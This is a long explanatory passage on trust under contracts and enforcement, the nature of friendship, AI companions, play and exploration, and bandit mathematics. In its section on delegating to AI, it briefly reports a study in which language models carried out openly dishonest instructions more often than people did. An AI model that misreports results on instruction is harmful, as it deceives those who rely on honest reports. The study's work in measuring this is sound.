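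*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) recorded each family's lateness separately at ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness rose again under the fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had already been late most often. One wouldn't expect this if the fine had mainly destroyed a strong sense of obligation, though these families may also have had the most use for extra time.

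Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, put the same situation to people in online surveys. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and the fine did not change their moral and social concerns about lateness in the way it would have to if the popular explanation, that the fine removed parents' guilt, were right. Answers about an imaginary pick-up are weaker evidence than the behaviour of the parents of about 300 real children. But the field studies counted late arrivals and did not measure guilt, so the popular explanation remains a guess.

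### When the contract goes away

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested whether people who cooperate under a binding contract come to trust each other. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes their experiment, published in 2002. One player had $8 and could keep it or pass it to a partner, who would receive $24. The partner could then split the money evenly or keep $20 and return $4. Some participants played all four rounds without contracts. Others heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and after two rounds they heard that the partner had rejected it.

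Under the contract, everyone passed the money on. Once the contract was gone, only about 40 per cent did. Players who never had a contract passed the money on about 86 per cent of the time at the start, and their trust did not drop in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan's explanation is that good behaviour under a contract reveals little about a partner's character, as with an honest delivery under a deposit in the crate game.

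Part of the drop may have occurred because players heard that their partner had turned the contract down, not just that it had ended, which gave them some reason for suspicion. The experiment therefore shows that two rounds of enforced cooperation built too little trust to survive that news, but it does not show that the contract destroyed trust. Malhotra and Murnighan suggest non-binding contracts, such as spoken promises, which make expectations clear but leave each side a chance to show goodwill.

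The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi used "assurance" for what a binding contract provides, the expectation that people will behave well because they have an incentive to. He used "trust" for the expectation that they will do so because of their character and goodwill. Donath's "confidence" covers both. Dostoevsky's lieutenant colonel had assurance as long as another loan would follow, and he may have mistaken it for trust.

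Assurance can leave people unprepared for dealings it doesn't cover. Yamagishi, Cook and Watanabe argued in 1998 that Japanese subjects were less trusting and less trustworthy than American subjects because Japan had more structures that provided assurance. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, cite this as a real-world parallel to strong contract enforcement. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause, but it fits the behaviour of Malhotra and Murnighan's players.

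### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

Bohnet and colleagues studied levels of enforcement between none and full. Their game can be described as a customer deciding whether to hire a contractor. If the customer doesn't hire the contractor, each gets 50 cents. If the contractor is hired and does the job, each gets $1.50. If the contractor cheats and a court enforces the contract, the customer still gets $1.50, and the contractor gets $1.20 after paying the legal costs. If the contractor cheats and the court doesn't enforce the contract, the customer gets 20 cents and the contractor gets $2.50.

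| Chance of enforcement | Customer's average from hiring a cheat (staying at home pays $0.50) | Contractor's average from cheating (honest work pays $1.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 |
| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 |

If p is the chance of enforcement, a customer gains from hiring even a known cheat when 1.50p + 0.20(1 − p) is more than 0.50, or when p is above 23 per cent. Cheating stops paying when 1.20p + 2.50(1 − p) is less than 1.50, or when p is above 77 per cent.

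Bohnet and colleagues then assume that people can recognise honest contractors, as in Frank's theory of emotions, and that whichever type of contractor earns more becomes more common. When enforcement is weak, customers hire only contractors they believe to be honest, so honest contractors earn more and become more common. With medium enforcement, customers hire anybody, cheats earn more than honest contractors, and honesty dies out. With strong enforcement, both types do the job and earn the same, so neither becomes more common.

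The researchers tested the model on 154 subjects at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds, with a new partner each round in all but one session. The chance of enforcement in the first three rounds was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the session. In the sessions with changing partners, when the chance was 90 per cent, customers always hired, and contractors did 36 of the 42 jobs. At 50 per cent, customers hired 78 times out of 84, but contractors did only 25 of those jobs. At 10 per cent, customers hired only 41 times out of 81, and contractors did 21 of those jobs.

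For the last six rounds, enforcement was 10 per cent in every session. The share of hired contractors who did the job rose from 41 per cent in the fourth round to 77 per cent in the ninth, even though cheating still paid better. Of 69 contractors, 33 switched from cheating to honest work, and none switched back. By contrast, the eight pairs who stayed together all cooperated in the eighth round, but none did in the ninth, when they had no future dealings to protect.

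These results support the prediction about medium enforcement more strongly than the hopeful one about weak enforcement. Many customers chose not to deal when enforcement was weak, so in the ninth round only 26 of 69 possible deals went through. No session with changing partners completed more than 70 per cent of its possible deals at 10 per cent enforcement, compared with 86 per cent under strong enforcement. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that weak enforcement can in time be as efficient as strong enforcement, but in their own counts it falls slightly short.

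The contractors' improvement is also hard to explain with the model. In the model, honest types do well because customers can identify them, and an appendix to the paper proves that cheats win if customers learn nothing about individuals. But the players in the experiment were anonymous and saw only group totals. Contractors may have noticed that customers hired more often after a round with little cheating, and behaved well to keep the work coming. However, they no longer had that reason in the last round, when the rate of honest work was highest. Some had apparently come to prefer honest work, or at least got into the habit of it.

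### Institutions that support goodwill

Stronger enforcement can also increase the benefits of trust. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) set up small labour markets in which seven bosses hired from among ten workers over fifteen rounds. Workers could always take the wage and make little effort. To start bosses with either high or low trust, the researchers showed some of them trustworthy behaviour by workers in earlier sessions and showed others untrustworthy behaviour.

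With the weakest enforcement, bosses could break their promises about pay and could not recognise a worker from an earlier round. Wages and effort soon sank, regardless of how much bosses had trusted workers at the start. When wage promises became binding, trusting bosses paid more for a while, but too many workers took the money and shirked, so these bosses gradually stopped paying more.

Trust had a large and lasting effect only when bosses could also keep track of how each worker had behaved. Trusting bosses then offered good wages, found out who responded with effort, and kept paying those workers well, though effort fell near the end. Distrustful bosses offered low wages from the start, so they never discovered which workers would have worked harder for better pay. Bartling and colleagues also tested still stronger enforcement and found that it replaced trust.

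The rules that helped trust in this experiment made the bosses keep their promises and let them remember individuals, but left the workers free to be lazy or generous. Falk and Kosfeld's minimum instead restricted the person whose goodwill was in question. A contract that secures one side's promise can encourage goodwill from the other, which may partly explain why research on companies often finds contracts and trust together. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger as evidence of this kind.

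The broadest evidence that institutions can support goodwill comes from anthropology. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran bargaining games in 15 societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and wage workers. In the simplest game, one person received about a day's local wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the same community, who had no way to respond. Offers were fairer in communities more involved in markets, measured by the share of food that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, income and other factors. In some of the games, people who belonged to a world religion also made fairer offers.

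These comparisons can't show that markets made people fair, since fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade. They do count against the simple view that trading with strangers wears away goodwill. But none of the markets Henrich and colleagues studied had anything like a program that makes cheating impossible. Traders often had to rely on a stranger's honesty, and fairness towards strangers may have developed for that reason. The findings may therefore not apply to a market in which software guaranteed every deal.

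### Sending an AI to do the dealing

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the result of a die roll, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95 per cent reported honestly when they did it themselves. When they handed the reporting to an AI system, they only had to say how far it should aim for profit over accuracy and never had to tell it to lie. Between 12 and 16 per cent then remained fully honest. The researchers also gave people and language models written instructions, and the models carried out openly dishonest ones more often than people did.

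False reports took money from the experimenter's budget, not from a trading partner, so the experiment tested honesty more than trust. It suggests that guilt depends partly on how directly people do something wrong themselves. If so, delegation could weaken guilt's effect on behaviour without changing anyone's capacity to feel it.

In an online experiment with 3,552 participants, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues (2025) had people play standard two-person games in which ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decisions. Players who knew they were facing ChatGPT were less fair, trusting and cooperative, even though a person still received the other side's winnings. These effects disappeared when players couldn't be sure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. People apparently show less goodwill when no person is making the choice, which fits the idea that trust responds to goodwill in others.

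### What 45 minutes can show about a motive

Games like these show that people respond to more than payoffs. Bohnet and colleagues found that contractors' honesty depended on how long their group had played under weak enforcement, even when the money at stake was the same. The late parents also behaved differently after the fine was removed than before it was introduced, although the rules were the same. Habits or expectations can therefore outlast the institution that produced them.

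It is much harder to tell which motive lies behind the behaviour. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately leave open whether their honest contractors feel guilt, dislike unequal outcomes or want to return a kindness. Schilke and Schweitzer point out in *A Review of Experimental Research on Organizational Trust* that theorists treat trust as having several sides, including ability, benevolence and integrity, and as developing over time, whereas experimenters have mostly studied a narrower version. None of these games involves a relationship like that of two coffee traders who have been having dinner together for twenty years.

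The games are also very short. The "long run" in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment is nine rounds, or about 45 minutes. They consider this a demanding test because preferences had so little time to change. But if 33 people can become honest in less than an hour, they must already have had the capacity for honesty. Similarly, a worker who gives less to a controlling boss can still be generous to friends. The experiments show that people use the same drive more or less depending on the rules.

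The drive itself would vanish only if later generations grew up without it, or if minds that had it lost out to minds that didn't. An experiment on students can't test either possibility, because the rules they play under don't change their upbringing or evolutionary history. Bohnet and colleagues' model does describe selection between types of character, but it predicts no crowding out when enforcement is strong. These experiments also did not measure whether having a conscience brings some further disadvantage.

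## Friendship, and whether it survives when nobody needs a friend

A contract can govern the deliveries between the two friends who trade coffee, and insurance can cover the cargo, but neither would replace their friendship. Whether it would last once they had no practical use for each other depends on what friendship is and how much of it comes from need.

### What a friend is

Aristotle, in Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, distinguished friendships of utility, pleasure and character. In a friendship of utility, people love each other for what they get, as a host and a guest might. In a friendship of pleasure, which is common among the young, they enjoy each other's company. Both kinds end easily, because people stop being useful and tastes change. In a character friendship, two good people wish each other well for the other's own sake. Such friendships are rare and slow to form, because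 people have to have "eaten salt together" before they know each other, but they last as long as the friends stay good. Character friends are also useful and pleasant to each other, so a friend who helps on moving day may still be a friend of the best kind.

Modern philosophers mostly keep Aristotle's third kind of friendship but drop the demand for outstanding virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* finds three conditions in most accounts. Friends care about each other for the other's sake, are intimate in some way, and do things together partly for the sake of doing them together. Two neighbours who swap fence-building for house-painting don't meet the last condition. The caring also has to be mutual, so friendship, unlike love, can't be one-sided.

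Friends also value each other as particular people. One banknote can replace another without loss, but friends don't seem to be interchangeable in this way. If people love their friends for being witty and kind, though, it is hard to see why they shouldn't replace a friend when someone wittier and kinder comes along. The usual answer is that only the old friend shares their history, but this doesn't explain why history should justify staying with a friend who has lost the qualities that started the friendship. Most people are more confident that replacing the old friend would be wrong than they are in any theory of why.

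### Why the neediest are the worst credit risks

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favour helping someone who isn't a relative. Suppose a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning with him. If the two later swap places, each will have exchanged a one-in-two risk of death for a risk of about one in ten. Someone who accepted help and never gave any would do better still, unless others noticed and stopped helping. Trivers suggested that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, suspicion and guilt evolved to regulate this kind of trade.

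People complain that banks lend only to those who don't need the money, because those who need it most are the least likely to repay. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, argue that a seriously ill hunter-gatherer had the same problem. Holding out a branch to a drowning person takes little effort and restores a useful companion at once, but nursing a sick person takes months of effort and may fail. Selection should therefore have favoured people who abandoned their companions when help mattered most.

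Their solution is that people benefit from being irreplaceable. They put the argument in words, but a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a sick companion will die without nursing, and the helper loses c by providing it. With nursing, the companion recovers with probability q and goes on to provide benefits worth b. If the companion dies, the next best person will provide benefits worth r instead. Nursing benefits the helper when q(b − r) is greater than c. In the table, q is 0.8 and c is 3.

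| Sick companion | Provides (b) | Next best person provides (r) | Expected gain from nursing, before the cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine hunter, in a camp with several | 10 | 9 | 0.8 |
| The only one who speaks the neighbours' dialect | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The helper nurses the interpreter and abandons the hunter, even though the hunter provides more. Tooby and Cosmides think this pressure made people want to be valued for their individuality, want to develop unusual skills, and feel jealous when someone with the same talents joins their circle. These predictions match a good deal of ordinary life, but Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments that had tested them.

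In the same calculation, a translation device that anyone can carry is a substitute for the interpreter. It raises r from 1 to 6, and the helper then gains nothing by saving the interpreter. A good hospital would save the interpreter anyway, so the interpreter no longer has to be irreplaceable to someone to survive.

Tooby and Cosmides also describe how friendships can grow from almost nothing. Someone who values you highly will help you in a crisis, so you have a stake in that person's survival, which gives them a greater stake in yours. Suppose one person starts with a stake of 1 in the other, who starts with none, and each adds 90 per cent of the other's stake to their own starting stake. The two stakes settle at about 5.3 and 4.7. If each adds only half of the other's stake, they settle at about 1.3 and 0.7. The percentage depends on how much the two could do for each other, because the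 devotion of someone who can't help is worth little in evolutionary terms. If nobody could ever help anybody, natural selection would not maintain friendship through this process.

### The visitor who came out of duty

Evolution may have produced friendship because friends were useful, but a person can receive everything useful that a friend provides and still not have a friend. The philosopher Michael Stocker gave the best-known example in 1976. You are in hospital after a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits. You thank Smith for coming. Smith says it was only duty, and you take this for modesty until you talk more and realise it is literally true. Smith came because visiting you was the right thing to do, or because nobody else needed cheering up more, rather than because of you.

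Smith's visit cheered you up until you learned that Smith had come out of duty. You wouldn't mind if a nurse adjusted your drip out of duty, because the drip works equally well whatever the motive. But when a friend visits, the motive is a large part of what you wanted. This is the main reason friendship is hard to replace with the services friends provide.

Stocker was criticising moral theories such as consequentialism, which judges actions by how much good they do overall. Stocker argued that people who acted directly on such a theory could do everything friends do without ever acting out of friendship. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, replied that a theory can justify a motive without being the motive. In Railton's example, Juan does things for his wife Linda because he loves her. He also believes that the world is better when people have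 relationships like theirs, and he would live differently if he came to think otherwise, but he doesn't have this belief in mind when he takes care of Linda. If Smith had been like Juan, Smith could have visited out of affection and still thought, on reflection, that such visits make the world better.

*The Alienation Objection*, a page of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives another reply, which is that concern for the general good can include direct concern for particular people. That would make Smith's visit warmer, but Smith would still be no closer a friend to you than to anyone else.

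Some critics think Railton's reply doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Neera Badhwar argues that Juan has to value Linda for her own sake, but also only as long as doing so serves the overall good, and that the two contradict each other. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem lies in the conditions under which a person would end the relationship, whatever the person's motives within it.

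A friendship can have such conditions and still be a friendship, since most people would drop a friend who turned out to be a torturer. It seems to matter whether the condition concerns the friend. Cruelty does, but the total good in the world might require Juan to leave Linda through no fault of hers. A similar condition could apply to friendships that an economy allows because they are useful. For example, a company might encourage friendship among its staff because friends are less likely to resign. The affection could be real, as Juan's is, but the company would stop encouraging it once resignations no longer cost much.

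### Friendship as exchange or insurance

The LessWrong post *Friendship is transactional, unconditional friendship is insurance* argues that people make friends because they get something out of it, and that loyalty is a kind of mutual insurance. For example, someone who made a friend by playing basketball stays loyal when the friend breaks a leg, and expects the same in return. The post allows that people may not be conscious of any of this and may simply feel attached.

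Friends don't behave much like traders. Tooby and Cosmides observe that people see insisting on repaying a favour at once as a sign of weak friendship, and feel awkward about buying a friend's car. This is consistent with the post, because keeping exact accounts is a nuisance and would spoil the mood. But give and take doesn't require accounts at all. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe a simpler mechanism, in which an animal that receives help comes to like the helper and so helps in return, which looks like exchange even though neither animal is trying to trade.

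A better test of whether friendship is only a form of insurance is to imagine an insurer that would do everything an old friend would do in a crisis, more reliably and with less trouble. If friendship were only insurance, a sensible person would sign up and drop the friend. But people with excellent health insurance still want visitors when they are ill, which suggests that they value friends for more than practical help.

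Care for the dying is harder to interpret. The post mentions people who look after senile, bedridden partners. The insurance view can explain this as keeping a promise that the partner would also have kept, or as avoiding the disapproval of neighbours, who judge those who leave. It has more trouble explaining why the carer grieves when the death ends a burdensome obligation, since an insurer has no reason to grieve once it has paid out on a life policy.

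Insurance therefore plausibly explains why loyalty evolved, but it doesn't describe well what loyal people care about. Inferring their motives from loyalty's evolutionary origin is like assuming that couples who use contraception must really want children because sex evolved for reproduction. The insurance view does fit what Aristotle called friendships of utility, and many of those would probably end if insurance were cheap.

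### Whether friends have to need each other

Even if friends don't love each other for their usefulness, their love might depend on having chances to help each other. Tooby and Cosmides argue that close friends and fair-weather friends behave much alike in good times, so people learn who cares about them mainly when they are in trouble. In a safe and stable society, people may seldom be in trouble. They could then have many warm acquaintances and still feel lonely, because they have never found out whether anyone would make a sacrifice for them. This is a hypothesis, and Tooby and Cosmides offer no measurements of loneliness to support it.

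Helping may matter as much as being helped. Aristotle noticed that people often love those they help more than they are loved in return, even if they will never get anything back. He compared them to poets, who dote on their own poems. He also thought that rich people need friends because wealth is little use without someone to share it with. If nobody lacked anything, friends would have fewer chances to become attached by helping each other.

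Silver (1989), in *Friendship and trust as moral ideals*, supports the opposite conclusion. In many earlier societies, people relied on particular friends, patrons or sworn brothers for protection and other vital services. A man in the southern Philippines, asked why he had no friends outside his own community, replied "because I have no enemies". Markets, courts and bureaucracies later took over most of these services. Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, Silver argues that people who no longer depend on particular others for practical needs are freer to choose friends for who they are. The modern ideal of friendship is almost the opposite of a contract, because it is private and open-ended, has no terms for ending it, and is spoiled by keeping careful count of favours. In a companion article of 1990, Silver traced the idea to Adam Smith and other eighteenth-century Scottish thinkers,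 who expected commerce to let people choose friends out of sympathy rather than a need for allies.

Silver's thesis fits the coffee traders well. Once a smart contract handles the deliveries, neither has to wonder whether the other comes to dinner to protect the business. But the thesis is about ideals, mostly those of educated city-dwellers, and people may hold a purer ideal of friendship without having better friends. Silver also warns against treating older friendships as merely self-interested. Older societies openly honoured friends for providing for each other and saw no conflict between provision and love. History therefore suggests that friendship can survive losing much of its practical use, but it doesn't show that the loss makes friendship stronger.

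### Friends who can never help each other

Imagine two friends in a world like the one in Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, where machines do every useful job better than people. Neither friend will ever lend the other money, find them work or nurse them through an illness. They walk by the sea on Thursdays and argue about novels.

These two don't need each other in a crisis, but they still seem to be friends, because they care about each other, know each other well and spend time together by choice. Aristotle thought that even a supremely happy person would want friends, chiefly to share in conversation and thought. Fowers (2025), drawing on Aristotle, distinguishes goals that a person could in principle reach alone, such as a degree or retirement savings, from goods that people can have only with others, such as friendship. A machine could write a better essay on the novel than either friend,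 but it could not replace either of them on their walk together.

The two still need each other in a different way, since each could hurt the other by repeating a secret or gradually no longer turning up. Silver observes that a betrayed friend often loses more than the friendship had ever provided, and no insurer could make up for that loss. Their time is also limited. Tooby and Cosmides point out that people can't be in two places at once, so spending an afternoon with one friend means giving up other company. Even in a world of plenty, that would be some evidence of affection, though weaker than giving up food in a famine. Silver's view is therefore more convincing here, provided that friends can still disappoint each other and still have to choose whom to spend time with.

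### Friends who are copies of one mind

An emulation that copied itself could remove both of these conditions. The LessWrong post *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* describes a future in which people upload their minds and copy themselves into "clans". On some views of friendship, copies should make ideal friends. Aristotle called a friend "another self" and thought the best friends were alike in virtue. Copies would agree about what matters, enjoy the same things and understand each other's jokes.

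Two copies of the same mind have little to give each other as friends at the moment of copying. Neither can confide anything, because the other already remembers it. The philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argue that friends shape each other, as when one gets the other interested in opera or notices a stubbornness the other had never seen. But a perfect copy has the same tastes and blind spots. The philosopher Nancy Sherman reads Aristotle as saying that friends reach their values by deliberating together. Two copies who agree because each reached the same conclusion separately have not done this.

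The copies could be extremely useful to each other from the first day, sharing work and covering for each other's absences, and still not be very good friends. This would change as they lived apart. After a year in different cities, each would have stories the other hadn't heard, and after ten they might resemble identical twins who get on unusually well. Difference is therefore more important to friendship than mutual usefulness.

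Copying also affects everyone outside the clan. In the calculation about nursing, a spare copy makes r equal to b, so nobody gains anything practical by saving a particular copy. Someone who can send a copy to every dinner gives up very little by coming to yours. If your friend of twenty years died this morning and a copy made last night turned up with every memory intact, philosophers who think shared history makes friends irreplaceable would have to decide whether that history belonged to the copy. That depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which theories of friendship don't settle.

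### A companion that supplies every service

Of the three cases, only AI companions are something people can already try. These are chatbots, often with a name and a personality, that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. They are available at any hour, do not get bored and can remember what a user told them last month.

Two randomised studies from 2025 measured some of the effects of chatbots. In one, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. People who wanted social connection more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends.

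In the other, larger study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying whether it wrote or spoke and whether the conversations were personal. Compared with people who had open-ended conversations, those assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Every group had a chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. Neither study tested a companion that did everything a friend does, and the models were much weaker than today's. The two studies give little sign that brief daily use damages ordinary friendships, but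 some reason to watch the heaviest users.

AI companions are a harder case for Silver's thesis than banks or courts were. Those institutions took over lending and protection but left conversation to friends. AI companions compete for that conversation, and for the evenings that friends would otherwise spend together.

The post about life after AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can) argues that AI systems could be real friends, and eventually better friends than people are, since developers can train them to be patient, funny and kind. It asks readers to imagine discovering that their closest friend had been a robot all along, and suggests that most would be confused but would still care about the friend. This is a good argument that being made of silicon doesn't rule out friendship. But the robot in the story has seemed devoted for years, and readers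 probably assume that the devotion was real. If they learned that the robot had never cared about them, many would feel as Stocker's patient did.

One commenter on the post doubts that training would produce such care. In the commenter's view, AI friends would be too compliant and would have no lives of their own. If a company trained them to seem independent because customers liked it, that independence would be another way of pleasing customers. The commenter compares such friends to a superstimulus, an exaggerated imitation that triggers a natural response more strongly than the real thing does.

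However, the origin of an AI's affection doesn't settle whether it is real. If natural selection could produce real affection in humans because allies were useful, training might produce it in AIs because affectionate products sell. Nobody has a reliable test of whether it has, or of whether an AI feels anything at all. If it doesn't, the user has no friend, even if they enjoy the company, because friendship has to be mutual. Whether someone who never found out would be worse off depends on which theory of well-being is right.

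Even if a companion's affection were real, it would last only until the company that owned it decided to retrain it. In 2023 Replika, a popular companion app, removed its erotic role-play, and many users mourned as if they had lost a partner. They had not treated the companion as interchangeable with others, but the company could still change it without asking them. Cocking and Oakley's worry about the conditions that govern a relationship therefore applies here with some force.

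People who think friends should be able to need each other also object that the user of a perfect companion receives help but has no real chance to give any. Developers could build a companion with needs of its own, so that the user's kindness did it some good. Another commenter on the post asks whether creating a conscious being whose deepest wish is to date you would be a form of slavery. The same question arises for a being made to want your friendship. A companion with needs and a life of its own would avoid that objection only if it could also choose to spend its time with someone else.

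## Fun, boredom and play when exploration can be automated

Friends often have fun together, but people can also have fun alone, doing a crossword or skiing. Like friendship, fun probably has practical origins. Play gives young animals practice, and boredom pushes people to try things that may turn out to be useful. Software can now do much of this exploration, often faster than people can, so fun, like trust, could lose its practical use.

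### What fun is

People have fun while they are doing something, usually something a little new or difficult. Lying in a warm bath brings pleasure and looking back on a good year brings contentment, but neither is fun. Oh and Pham (2022) concluded from interviews, written accounts, experiments and photographs that people have fun when they are enjoyably absorbed in an activity and feel released from their usual restrictions. Novelty, company, spontaneity and a clear limit in time or place all help.

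Fun also differs from momentary happiness. People are happy about something, such as their team's victory, and can stay happy for days, whereas fun generally ends with the activity. Happiness depends more on whether people got what they hoped for, and meaning often adds to it, while a silly game can be great fun without meaning anything. Oh and Pham don't list challenge as a condition of fun, and joking with colleagues takes little effort. But much of the fun people seek, from climbing to chess, would disappear if it were easy. A drug that kept everyone blissful could therefore give them plenty of pleasure without any fun.

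Play is far older than the modern sense of the word "fun", which dates only from the eighteenth century. Oh and Pham connect the demand for fun with factory work and compulsory schooling, which made everyday life more regimented and release from it more attractive.

### Why animals play

Most vertebrates and some invertebrates play. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, uses Gordon Burghardt's definition of play as repeated behaviour that seems to have no function, differs from the serious version of that behaviour, and starts when the animal is relaxed. Play takes energy and can distract animals from predators, so biologists expect it to bring some benefit.

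The most common explanation of play is that it is practice, but foraging is better practice for foraging and also provides food. In *The practicality of practice*, Mallpress and Špinka (2023) used a mathematical model to find when a young mammal should play anyway. In each of 200 periods, the animal forages, plays or rests. In the standard version, foraging has an 80 per cent chance of improving the animal's skill and usually brings in food. Play has a 50 per cent chance of improving it, brings in no food and uses more energy, but carries a tenth of the risk from predators.

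Mallpress and Špinka's model worked backwards from adulthood to find an animal's best choice at every point, and the best plan often included play. When play improved the animal's chance of reproducing, this result held across a wide range of parameter values. When play improved only foraging, small changes to those values could make it almost disappear. Because the model assumes that play teaches something, it shows only that practice could explain play. If practice is the explanation, an emulation copied from a trained adult would have little reason to play, because it would start with the adult's skills.

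Play may also be a form of exploration. Young children are unfocused and impulsive, yet they learn remarkably well. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* explains this by treating childhood as a time to explore, so that adults can use what they learned as children.

Children at play do not explore efficiently, though. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) put a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on a carpet. When the experimenter asked four- and five-year-olds to help by fetching the box, all 19 went straight to it. When she invited another 19 to play a game of getting it, 12 took a needlessly difficult route, nearly all of them by carefully following the spiral. In another experiment, a ball was as likely to be in a single drawer as somewhere in a set of twelve. Of 20 children who needed the ball for a toy, 17 looked in the single drawer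 first. Of 20 playing hide-and-seek, 14 chose to search the twelve, even though most children knew which search was easier.

The word "game" may have prompted some of this behaviour, but the children were not simply gathering information with as little effort as they could. Chu and Schulz suggest that people enjoy inventing problems for themselves, and that solving them sometimes leads to ideas that nobody would have found by pursuing a practical goal.

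Biologists also suggest that play may strengthen social bonds or display an animal's fitness to others. Some play may have no function of its own, as when dolphins that blow bubbles to catch fish keep blowing them when there are no fish. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they point to different substitutes for play. Copied skills could replace practice, a search program could replace exploration, and an inspector could replace display.

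### Boredom as an end in itself

The best-known argument that people value exploration for its own sake is Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). Yudkowsky lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. In the essay, an activity becomes boring when it no longer teaches anything new, so playing the same video game level forever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time.

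Some repeated activities have to be exempt from boredom. People don't want to get bored with breathing, which supports everything else they do, or with learning from evidence, which leads to something different each time. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own code. It then sees itself running the same sorting routine for every position, and all its games start to look alike. He concludes that people should seek novelty at the level of the games, which lies between the code and the general habit of thinking.

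Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind has to explore to find out what works, but doesn't have to get bored or want novelty to do so. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would put a lot of effort into research at first, because a better method would benefit all its later production. As discoveries became rarer, it would do less research and put more effort into repeating the best method it had found. Human boredom evolved to make people explore, but people now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, just as couples who use contraception still want sex.

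Some readers of the essay doubted that people are like this. One pointed to people who enjoy playing the same racing game thousands of times or going bowling every week. Another noted that interest returns after a rest, so strawberries every six months may stay nearly as good. These are fair objections to the essay as a description of people, but Yudkowsky says it is mainly about how boredom ought to work in the long run. The objections also suggest that a good life may need less novelty than the essay implies, though even the bowler would probably object to bowling the same frame forever.

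### Choosing between slot machines

Mathematicians study the balance between exploring and using existing knowledge by imagining a gambler facing several slot machines. Suppose one of two machines pays out on 50 per cent of plays and the other on 60 per cent, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. Every ten plays on the worse machine produce one fewer win on average than ten on the better one. But a gambler who stops trying both too early may settle on the worse machine.

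Call the worse machine's chance of paying p and the better one's q. How easily their results can be told apart depends on the quantity

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For chances of 0.5 and 0.6, I is about 0.0204. After m trials, the chance that the better machine has looked as bad as the worse one is roughly e^(−Im), so each further trial cuts the risk of a mistake by the same proportion. A lasting mistake could cost something on every one of n plays, so a good learner has to reduce the risk to about 1/n. That takes about ln(n)/I trials.

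Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a formula for the minimum number of times, in the long run, that any rule that does well whatever the odds must try the worse machine. They also constructed rules that need no more trials than this minimum. The table applies their formula, which is only a rough guide for small numbers of plays.

| Number of plays | Trials of the worse machine (50% against 60%) | Share of all plays | Trials if the better machine pays 90% |
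|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 34% | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 0.07% | 27 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,015 | 0.0001% | 41 |

Multiplying the number of plays by a thousand adds only another 338 trials of the worse machine, so its share of plays shrinks towards zero. A gambler who instead picked a machine at random on every tenth play would play the worse machine about 50,000 times in a million and lose out on about 5,000 wins, compared with 68 under the best rules. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a constant supply of novelty is not the most efficient way to explore, at least when the odds never change.

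*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a simple rule that comes close to the best possible result. The learner scores each machine by adding a bonus to its average payout so far, then plays the one with the highest score. The bonus is larger for machines with few trials and grows slowly with the total number of plays, so the learner returns to a neglected machine from time to time. The bonus has much the same effect as curiosity, but a program can calculate it without finding anything interesting.

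### When the payouts keep changing

In real life, the odds do change. A learner using the fixed-odds formula tries the worse machine about once in 20 plays around the thousandth play, but only about once in 20,000 around the millionth. If that machine had become the better one, the learner might not find out for a very long time.

Garivier and Moulines's *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proved that any rule whose losses grow only logarithmically under fixed odds can do badly when the odds suddenly change. It also studied learners that forget old results, for instance by averaging only recent ones. Such a learner's estimates become uncertain again for slot machines it hasn't tried recently, so it goes back to them.

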